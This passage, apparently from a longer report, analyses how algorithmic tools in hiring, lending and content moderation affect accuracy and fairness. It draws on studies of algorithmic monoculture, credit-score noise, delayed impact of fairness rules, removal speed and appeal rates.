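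Sharing a tool can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse overall once every firm adopts it. Suppose two employers hire one person each, in random order, and one applicant is outstanding. Each employer's own review ranks that applicant first half the time, independently of the other's. A shared tool does so 70 percent of the time. A review or tool that misses the applicant ranks them far down the list. If both employers use the tool, the chance that one of them hires the outstanding applicant is 70 percent. If both rely on their own reviews, the chance is 75 percent, because the second employer may notice the applicant when the first doesn't.

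Each employer still has a reason to buy the tool. Buying it raises an employer's chance of getting the outstanding applicant from 32.5 to 35 percent if the other employer uses it, and from 37.5 to 52.5 percent if the other doesn't. So both buy it, and each ends up with a 35 percent chance, down from 37.5 percent when neither used it. Firms could avoid some of this loss by taking account of their competitors. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that hiring can improve greatly when firms do this instead of all interviewing the applicants with the highest scores.

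Raghavan has since argued that the danger to applicants is exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, observe that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are. It may also make discrimination easier to find, because investigators have only one ranking to examine. They add that a single tool could combine several algorithms and so keep the benefit of separate assessments, although it is unclear whether this is practical.

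The argument about numbers is right for one round of hiring with a fixed number of jobs, but it is less reassuring if the same people compete again later. A shared tool that doesn't change could leave out the same ten each time, while separate tools would be more likely to reject different people. Long unemployment does lasting damage, so ten people who each miss one round may suffer less in total than one person who misses ten.

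### What bias audits have changed

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools audited for bias and to publish the results. Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find only five companies' published audits. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

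Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes. With so few audits published at the start and such poor compliance checks since, it is hard to tell whether the law has changed who gets hired.

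Even with stricter enforcement, the audits could miss large racial differences in individual positions, because the city's guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers and positions. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. These failures occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the researchers think they have probably underestimated the problem.

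A selection rate also depends on how many people apply. If better advertising brought 200 more women into the invented employer's pool, and the number of women on the corrected shortlist rose from 30 to 35, women's selection rate would fall to 7 percent, against 9.3 percent for men. The ratio of women's rate to men's would drop from 1 to 0.75, even though more women would reach the recruiter.

*Null Compliance* (2024) explains that the New York audits measure differences by race and gender, not whether a tool identifies people who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would very likely pass. There is little public evidence on whether commercial tools identify good workers. Bommasani and colleagues had access to millions of pymetrics decisions but could not tell whether the people the company recommended were better at the work. The pymetrics models learn to recognise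 applicants who play the games like current employees, which is useful only if the games measure something that matters in the job.

These audits don't cover age or disability, but both are at issue in the best-known US lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

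A hundred rejections of one applicant are not enough to show that a single tool caused them. If each application had a 2 percent chance of success and employers decided independently, about 13 percent of people who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected every time. Stronger evidence would come from the vendor's records, which can show how its software scored the same person for many employers and how it scored similar applicants who were younger, white or not disabled.

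## Lending: missing credit data, changing borrowers and many lenders

Researchers have better evidence on lending than on hiring, because credit files record how people repay their debts, including people a particular lender refused. This evidence suggests that in the US mortgage market, a better scoring model would do little to close the gap in accuracy between groups, while better data could considerably raise approvals for minority applicants. Whether more approvals help the borrowers depends on how many of them repay.

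### From credit file to loan

A credit bureau collects records of people's loans, card balances and missed payments. Scoring software uses these records to estimate how likely someone is to default, and converts the estimate into a score. Default typically means falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The lender combines the score with other information, such as the applicant's income and, for a mortgage, the value of the house, and approves the loan if the estimated chance of repayment is above a cutoff.

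The cutoff depends on what the lender would gain or lose. If a bank earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $400 when one defaults, it breaks even on applicants with an 80 percent chance of repaying. If a default costs $1,000, the break-even point rises to 91 percent. The bank can charge risky applicants more interest instead of refusing them. When 5 percent of similar borrowers default on a one-year loan and the bank loses 40 percent of the loan each time, it needs about two percentage points of extra interest to cover the losses.

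The borrower's payments then go into the credit file and affect the next score. If every lender refuses an applicant, the file gains no new payments, so the next lender knows as little about the applicant as the last one did.

### Thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how accurately a widely used US credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different groups of mortgage applicants. They linked the credit records of 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and lender data. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and used the credit bureau's income estimates. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether these applicants had fallen behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans.

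The main measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The model may fit minority applicants badly because the law forbids it to use ethnicity, or because they make up a small part of the training data. The problem could also be the data, if some groups' credit files contain too little to predict from. To find out which, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. These models were about as accurate as the commercial score. Fitting a separate model to each group did not meaningfully narrow the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training. Blattner and Nelson note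 that Andreas Fuster and colleagues had found similarly small changes from fitting separate models.

The credit files made much more difference. For people with only one or two accounts on file, the score ranked pairs correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for people with ten to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have so few accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious default on file, which makes later behaviour harder to predict. Such differences explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy.

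Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income applicants may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. More data helps only if it adds predictive information to the existing file. They also tried adding records of payday loans, which many ordinary credit files lack, but this did not narrow the gap.

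A noisy score can keep a good borrower from getting a loan even if the lender treats everyone alike. Suppose applicants have an average score of 650, and a bank lends to people whose true score it estimates at 700 or more. An applicant with a long credit history scores 740. The bank gives the score 80 percent of the weight and the average 20 percent, arrives at 722 and approves the loan. Another applicant also scores 740, but has so little credit history that the bank gives the score only 40 percent of the weight. Its estimate is then 686, and it refuses the loan. If the average applicant were above the cutoff, noise would instead help weak applicants get loans.

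To estimate how many loans this noise prevents, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how well lenders tell good risks from bad ones. They used the fact that banks lend more in poorer areas just before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages such lending. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. A default rate much higher than that of the bank's average borrower means the bank is good at ranking risk, while a similar rate means its information is nearly useless.

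By these estimates, the random error in the score varied 2.2 times as widely for minority applicants as for others. Borrowers near the cutoff defaulted at similar rates, 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others, so there was no sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. Yet lenders approved only about 35 percent of minority applicants, compared with more than half of others.

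Blattner and Nelson then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups. Minority approvals rose by eight percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from lenders no longer refusing people who deserved a loan. For low-income applicants, approvals rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also identified people who should not have been approved. The estimates for this group are less reliable because bank examinations had a weaker effect on lending to them.

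These gains come from a simulation, mainly of people refinancing a mortgage, that assumes the better data is available. A real lender would have to find records that make the scores more precise, and the payday-loan data did not. The result is still the best evidence here that changing one part of a lending system, its data, could widen access.

In another simulation, lenders used only the credit score, and wrongful refusals became more unequal between groups. The other information lenders use, including applicants' debts relative to their income and what staff learn from dealing with them, must therefore partly make up for the score's weaknesses. Loan officers who look beyond the score may correct some of its errors, whereas reviewers in the face-matching experiments saw only the same photographs as the software and often overruled correct answers. But the simulation does not separate the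 officers' judgement from figures that software could use just as well, so it does not show that officers should override scores more often.

### When more approvals lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group after a bank adopts a fairness rule. Their model covers one round of lending. If *ρ* is a borrower's chance of repaying, *g* the points gained by repaying and *d* the points lost by defaulting, the expected change in the borrower's credit score is

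*Δ = ρ × g − (1 − ρ) × d*

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank that earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default has a stricter cutoff of 80 percent, so as long as it only maximises profit, it makes no loans that lower borrowers' scores on average.

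Suppose this bank serves a group of 400 people and a smaller, disadvantaged group of 100. In the larger group, 280 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and 120 have a 50 percent chance. The table describes the smaller group.

| Chance of repaying | People | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | $50 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | −$50 | +7.5 |
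| 50% | 70 | −$150 | −37.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank approves everyone who has a 90 percent chance of repaying, which is 70 percent of the larger group and 10 percent of the smaller one. The smaller group's average score rises by 5.25 points.

A regulator now requires equal approval rates. The bank could refuse more people in the larger group, but each percentage point cut from that group's approval rate would lose it four good loans, worth $200 in total. Approving one more person in the smaller group costs at most $150. So the bank approves 70 people in the smaller group, including 40 who are as likely to default as to repay. Those 40 lose more points in total than the other 30 gain, and the group's average score falls by 8.25 points.

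An intermediate policy would raise the group's average score the most. If the bank approved the 30 people with a 70 or 90 percent chance of repaying, the average would rise by 6.75 points, and the bank would make $1,000 less than with no rule. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for such an outcome directly instead of equalising approval rates. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method for training a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping its estimated later effects on people within set limits. To use it, a lender would need to know how its earlier decisions had affected people.

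The average score is a narrow measure of how the group is doing. Under the equal-approval rule, about 43 of the 70 borrowers in the smaller group repay, compared with nine when the bank maximises profit. The additional 34 have had a loan, perhaps to buy a car or start a business, and now have better credit records. But 27 people have defaulted instead of one. The average score can't show whether the rule has harmed the group, because that depends on how one weighs the benefits to those who repaid against the additional defaults.

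The example also depends heavily on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the same 70 approvals would raise the group's average by 12 points. Liu and colleagues chose their values for illustration and did not measure them.

They also ran the model on about 300,000 real credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, but requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay did not. When a default cost ten times as much as the bank earned on a repaid loan, neither rule lowered the average. In theory, either rule can raise or lower a group's average score. A fairness rule is less likely to do damage if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay, since the extra borrowers are then safer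 than the bank thinks.

Borrowers can also respond to a model by improving their credit or by giving up. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three online experiments on these responses, with almost 1,500 participants. Each application to a simulated bank cost 50 coins, and an approval paid 100. For another five coins, participants could try to raise their credit score before applying. Some participants faced a model that treated two groups equally, while others faced one that favoured one of the groups.

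The bias didn't change how often people tried to improve their scores or whether they kept applying, but people in the disfavoured group considered the model less fair. A game with at most ten applications is weak evidence about real borrowers. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that customers who keep applying think its model is fair.

### What other lenders can correct

Applicants can try another bank if one refuses them. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) simulated a market of 1,000 people, half of them in a disadvantaged group with lower chances of repaying. In each of 50 periods, 100 people applied for loans. Lenders estimated each applicant's chance of repaying, with some error, and approved those above a cutoff. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's chance of repaying the next one by five percentage points, and defaulting lowered it by five. The paper compared the share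 of good borrowers in each group who got a loan.

With a single lender, a higher cutoff widened the gap between the groups. With a second lender, the market-wide gap was smaller than either lender would have produced alone, because each approved some good borrowers the other refused. A bank's own approval figures can therefore make access to credit look more unequal than it is.

Better models did not always help. In one test, two lenders with a cutoff of 80 percent were less accurate for the disadvantaged group than for the other. When the researchers raised the accuracy for the disadvantaged group to match, fewer good borrowers got loans and the gap widened. Some people had cleared the high cutoff because the cruder estimates were too high for them, and the better model removed those errors.

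This seems to contradict Blattner and Nelson, who found that more precise scores would help minority applicants. But the lenders in the two studies treat a noisy score differently. Ray and colleagues' lenders take it at face value, so an error can push someone over the cutoff. Blattner and Nelson's lenders know that the score is unreliable and give it less weight, so a high score helps a good applicant with a thin file less than it should. The effect of a better model therefore depends on which of these a real lender resembles.

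In a larger simulation with 20 lenders, the gap was small when everyone applied to all of them. It widened when people in the disadvantaged group applied to only three, chosen at random. If each lender independently refuses a good applicant 80 percent of the time, about 1 percent of good applicants who apply to all 20 are refused by every lender, compared with 51 percent of those who apply to three. The gap narrowed again when the disadvantaged group applied to three of the more lenient lenders, but it narrowed less if those lenders charged more, which caused more defaults.

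Real lenders are less independent than this. Many use scores based on the same credit files, so an applicant with little credit history has the same problem at each of them. Ray and colleagues' case for lenient lenders also depends on the assumption that repaying helps a borrower as much as defaulting hurts. In Liu and colleagues' figures, defaulting hurts more, so a lender that accepted people with a 50 percent chance of repaying would lower many of its customers' scores.

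In both of these models, a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. *FairSense* (2025) notes that people may respond to a refusal by applying elsewhere, and that the credit checks for those applications can lower their scores. Liu and colleagues consider this effect small compared with that of a default. People whom every lender turns down are probably harmed more by being unable to build a credit record. Blattner and Nelson warn that this exclusion can perpetuate itself, because people without loans keep the thin credit files that make lenders refuse them.

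Competition from newer kinds of lender has had a modest effect on prices. Ray and colleagues cite research on US mortgages in which Black and Latino borrowers paid more interest than otherwise similar borrowers. The gap was 0.079 percentage points at traditional lenders and 0.053 points at financial technology firms, which rely more on algorithms. On a $200,000 mortgage, that is about $158 and $106 a year. The gap is a third smaller at the technology firms, but they may attract different customers, so their algorithms may not explain the whole difference.

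### US fair-lending rules after 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other characteristics. For decades Regulation B, which implements the act, also included an "effects test". Under this test, a practice that disadvantaged a protected group could be illegal unless the lender could justify it, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability.

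The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, has removed the test. It proposed the change in November 2025 and adopted it in April 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Since 21 July, Regulation B has covered only intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

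The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they placed branches or advertised. And it restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that have had trouble getting loans. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them.

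Mortgage lenders still face a broader standard because the Supreme Court has interpreted a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, as allowing disparate-impact claims (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B*, 2026). A mortgage applicant may therefore be able to challenge a practice that a credit card applicant cannot, at least while the new rule stands.

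Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. Fair-housing and consumer groups and two firms sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

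Under the revised Regulation B, a lender whose model ignores race and sex has less legal reason to check whom it refuses. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that such a model can still be less accurate for minority applicants, because their credit files contain less information. The old test did not necessarily make this illegal, since a lender could argue that it was using the best score available. Separate cutoffs for each group, which Liu and colleagues' fairness rules generally require, were legally doubtful even before the revision.

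Lenders should still be able to gather more information about people with short credit histories, or offer them small first loans, because a short credit history is not a protected characteristic. A first loan would give reliable borrowers the record they lack, but for someone likely to default, it could make the next refusal more certain.

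## Content moderation: rare violations and very large volumes

About one in 15 borrowers near a mortgage lender's cutoff defaults, while perhaps one post in a thousand on a social media platform breaks a serious rule. Software screens every post, so even a low false positive rate produces an enormous number of wrongly flagged posts. Catching more violations may not protect many people either, because a post can reach most of its audience before the platform removes it.

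### The arithmetic of a billion posts

Suppose people publish a billion posts a day, of which 0.1 percent, or one million, break the rules. A classifier catches 90 percent of the violations and flags 1 percent of the innocent posts. It flags 900,000 violations and almost ten million innocent posts, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. If engineers halve the false positive rate, about 15 percent of its flags are correct, and it still flags about five million innocent posts a day.

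The false positive rate *f* that a platform needs is

*f = c × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v*

where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of violations the classifier catches, and *v* is the share of flags that should be right. For 90 percent of flags to be right in this example, the false positive rate must fall to 0.01 percent, a hundredth of its original value. For a kind of violation that occurs in one post in 10,000, it must fall to 0.001 percent.

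Real platforms can do much better than the invented classifier by removing posts automatically only when their scores are very high. Meta calls the positive predictive value of its removals "precision." Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at over 90 percent on Facebook and over 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91 and 92 percent, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also estimated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people published in the third quarter of 2025. People published hundreds of billions of posts that quarter, and an error rate below 0.1 percent could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

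Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers estimate precision by relabeling a sample of removed posts. The figure doesn't count violations that Meta missed, so a company can improve it by raising the threshold for removal, which leaves more harmful posts online. A high average can also hide low precision in one category. If 95 percent of removals are for spam and 95 percent of those are correct, overall precision is about 91 percent even if only 20 percent of the other removals, say for threats, are correct.

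### How many people see a post before its removal

A count of removed posts gives the same weight to a post that nobody saw and one that reached ten million people. How many people see a post depends on how widely the platform's ranking software recommends it and how soon somebody finds the violation.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, define a post's half-life as the time it takes to attract half of the direct responses it will ever get. They cite estimates of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. A platform that takes a day to remove a post therefore acts well before the half-life on YouTube but long after it on Twitter.

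Their model treats harmful posts like an infection. Each one leads directly to *n* more on average, and those lead to others, so a single post produces a total of 1 / (1 − *n*), counting itself. If moderators remove every harmful post after a fixed delay, each has time to produce only *m* others. The total falls by

*R = (n − m) / (1 − m)*

For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, Schneider and Rizoiu estimated a typical *n* of 0.75 and a half-life of seven and a half minutes, with about 86 percent of direct responses arriving within a day. Removing a post after 24 hours lowers the number of direct responses only from 0.75 to 0.65, but it cuts the total by 29 percent, from four posts to about 2.8, because preventing a response also prevents the responses to it. For #americafirst, where posts spread less, the reduction was 13 percent. The researchers assume that moderators also find all the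 harmful responses on time, and their data covers everyone who used the hashtags, whether or not the tweets did any harm.

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues followed the public Facebook posts of 2,551 US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Posts got 90 percent of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, posts that later disappeared stayed up for a median of 21 hours, and their removal prevented only 21 percent of the engagement the researchers predicted they would have had if left up.

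Six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts. Judged by number alone, these 1,416 removals would have looked like decisive action, but they prevented less than 1 percent of the predicted engagement. The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post. They could also have missed posts that disappeared within a day, so these figures may understate the effect of Facebook's fastest removals.

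In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) proposed "prevented dissemination" as a measure of what removals achieve. According to Northeastern University (2025), they found that removals on Facebook prevented 24 to 30 percent of predicted engagement and that most of the removed posts were spam.

Speed can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a platform removes 60 percent of violating posts, each after it has received 80 percent of the views it would otherwise get. This prevents 12 percent of the views of violating posts. A classifier that caught 90 percent of them just as late would prevent 18 percent. If the platform kept the old classifier but removed the same posts after 20 percent of their views, it would prevent 48 percent.

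Finding a violating post often takes longer than deciding what to do about it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates from the 2024 entries that content platforms classed as illegal had stayed up for an average of six days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms report that they usually act within a day of being notified, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone flags the content. If so, a classifier that found violations at upload would help far more than one that judged reported posts more accurately.

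These delays may not be typical. Of the content they moderate, platforms remove over 99 percent for breaking their own rules, without classing it as illegal. Copyright cases make up 92 percent of the YouTube entries, and the hate speech in those entries stayed up for an average of 12 days.

Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 users. Removing posts after an average delay of less than nine hours cut exposure by about 95 percent or more, and removing them after an average of one day cut it by about 60 percent. The 60 percent reduction is much larger than the one in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, partly because an average of one day includes many posts that come down within hours. Both papers' results come from models, not from a platform that changed how quickly it removes posts.

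Faster removal leaves less time to judge whether a post breaks the law, and heavy fines for missing a deadline encourage platforms to delete lawful posts. Truong and colleagues suggest immediately removing only posts that are obviously illegal. A platform can show a doubtful post to fewer people while someone reviews it.

### From flag to appeal

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes what Facebook did in 2022 when its software flagged a comment as possibly threatening or inciting violence. The software had two thresholds. It hid comments above the first from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted those above the second and warned the writer. Facebook also barred people who had recently broken the rules from posting for a day.

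Platforms send other flagged posts to human reviewers, who can review only a limited number. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that Facebook had 15,000 moderators, each handling 600 to 800 cases a day. At 700 cases in an eight-hour shift, a moderator has 41 seconds for each. The whole workforce could handle roughly ten million cases a day, slightly fewer than the number the invented classifier flags.

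The next table shows what happens if the invented platform can review only two million flags a day. In this scenario, reviewers take flags in random order and always judge them correctly.

| Change | Flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Violations reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 million | 8.3% | 165,000 |
| Classifier catches 99% of violations, not 90% | 11.0 million | 9.0% | 180,000 |
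| False positive rate halved | 5.9 million | 15.3% | 305,000 |
| Twice as many reviews | 10.9 million | 8.3% | 331,000 |
| False positive rate cut to 0.01% | 1.0 million | 90% | 900,000 |

The classifier that catches 99 percent flags 90,000 more violations, but reviewers find only 15,000 more because the rest stay in the queue. Reducing false positives helps much more, since reviewers then spend less time on innocent posts. Even with the false positive rate halved, about 595,000 correctly flagged violations a day go unreviewed.

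Meta has begun to improve this part of the process by using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform could also review the fastest-spreading posts first, which would reduce exposure without a better classifier or more staff.

Deleting a comment can also change what people do next. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied this with 412 million Facebook comments. Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are much like those just below it, so a jump in later behaviour at the threshold is probably an effect of deletion. Among threads with no more than 20 earlier comments, those just below the threshold had an average of 1.5 later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and a deletion reduced that number by about 0.9. This was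 partly because people wrote fewer comments overall, but rule-breaking fell proportionally more. People other than the original offender also broke the rules less.

Deleting a first-time offender's comment roughly halved the number of their comments that were hidden or deleted over the next week. The effect on rule-breaking lasted at least four weeks, by which time the deletion no longer clearly affected how much they posted. Hiding comments had no measurable effect on later behaviour, though it still limited who saw them.

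This is good evidence that automated moderation can do more than remove individual comments, but it covers only US users and comments with scores near Facebook's thresholds. Facebook's own system also counted the later violations, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways it missed would appear to have improved.

Penalties also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrong flag can lead to a suspension as well as a lost post. Some people break rules without knowing them. Meta lets users clear a first, less serious violation by completing a short course, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that almost half of those who responded had not known the rule they broke.

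Users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* puts the share of full or partial reversals at 39 percent for the second half of 2025, though TikTok, Meta and Google dominate that total.

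These reversal rates do not mean that 30 or 39 percent of all decisions are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If half of the wronged users appeal, along with 5 percent of the others, the platform receives 95 appeals and should reverse 50. The reversal rate is 53 percent, although only 10 percent of the removals were mistakes. The other 50 mistakes remain undetected. If a successful appeal takes several days, a restored Facebook post has already missed the period when most people would have seen it.

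Platforms also wrongly leave posts up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes under the DSA, reviewed more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech. It overturned 70 percent of those refusals, Courthouse News reports. Like the platforms' own figures, this is not an overall error rate, because people choose which cases to dispute.

### Meta's change of January 2025

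In January 2025 Meta changed how it used its classifiers. It had estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024, when it made millions a day, might be mistakes. For less serious violations, it now relies more on users to report a post before it acts. It switched off some automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before removing a post. It also improved some classifiers, so both the classifiers and the rest of the system changed.

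By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States, and by August it reported a reduction of more than 75 percent. The prevalence of violating content, its estimated share of views, stayed about the same in most categories. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. Violent and graphic content rose more, as the table shows.

| Quarter | Graphic content as a share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
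|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled, but the change in labelling makes figures from before and after mid-2025 hard to compare. Still, Meta attributed a further increase in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its effort to reduce mistakes. More people saw violent images, while fewer had posts removed by mistake. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, however, fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent between late 2025 and mid-2026. Meta credits large language models that found violations its other systems had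 missed.

The digital rights group SMEX argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes mainly because it looks for fewer violations. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals in some categories fell by as much as half. If a platform halves its removals at random, its mistakes also halve, but each remaining removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Meta's US mistakes eventually fell by more than half, which suggests some gain in accuracy. But the two figures cover different places and kinds of content, so they can't show how large the gain was.

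Fewer mistaken removals are a benefit, even if they come from moderating less. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors. EFF (2025) pointed to reports that some of these errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the most detailed criticism in June 2026. It used language models to classify nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. ASIS International (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

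The abusive share therefore rose much less than the count, from 1.1 to 1.4 percent. Threats of violence increased from about 8 to 14 in every 10,000 comments, while bullying stayed at about 71. The count matters more to a politician who receives the threats, but the rate is more informative for judging Meta's change in enforcement, because Meta had also started recommending more political content, which probably attracted many of the extra comments. A new president had also just taken office, and the analysis had no comparison group to separate the effect of that from the effects of Meta's changes.

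The group put its models' accuracy at about 79 percent. That can't be their accuracy across all the comments, because misclassifying 21 percent of them would have flagged far more than the 102,000 comments counted as abusive. If the figure means that 79 percent of the flagged comments were abusive, about a fifth of the count is wrong.

Meta questioned the findings and said the prevalence of hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025. Both the findings and Meta's statement could be right, since abuse of politicians can increase sharply without much changing hate speech's share of everything people view on Facebook. Meta had also scaled back automated enforcement against violence and incitement, the policy area where Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had found that deletions reduced later violations.

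### Scanning for child abuse material

Companies also scan for child sexual abuse material, where missing an image or falsely accusing someone can ruin lives. US companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. Software can compare uploads with a list of images investigators have already identified, and this rarely produces a false match. To find new images, a company needs a classifier that judges what a picture shows, and the base-rate problem applies again.

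Suppose a company scans a billion private photographs, of which one in a million is abuse material. Its classifier catches 90 percent of the abuse images and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the innocent ones. In the earlier example, that false positive rate was low enough for 90 percent of flags to be right. Here the classifier finds 900 abuse images but also flags about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its flags are right.

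In 2022 The New York Times reported that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's genitals because a nurse needed to see an infection. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google did not restore the account. A classifier that recognised the contents of photographs more accurately might still have flagged them, because his reason for taking them made them innocent. If Google had asked him before it acted, he could have shown a reviewer the request from the doctor's office.

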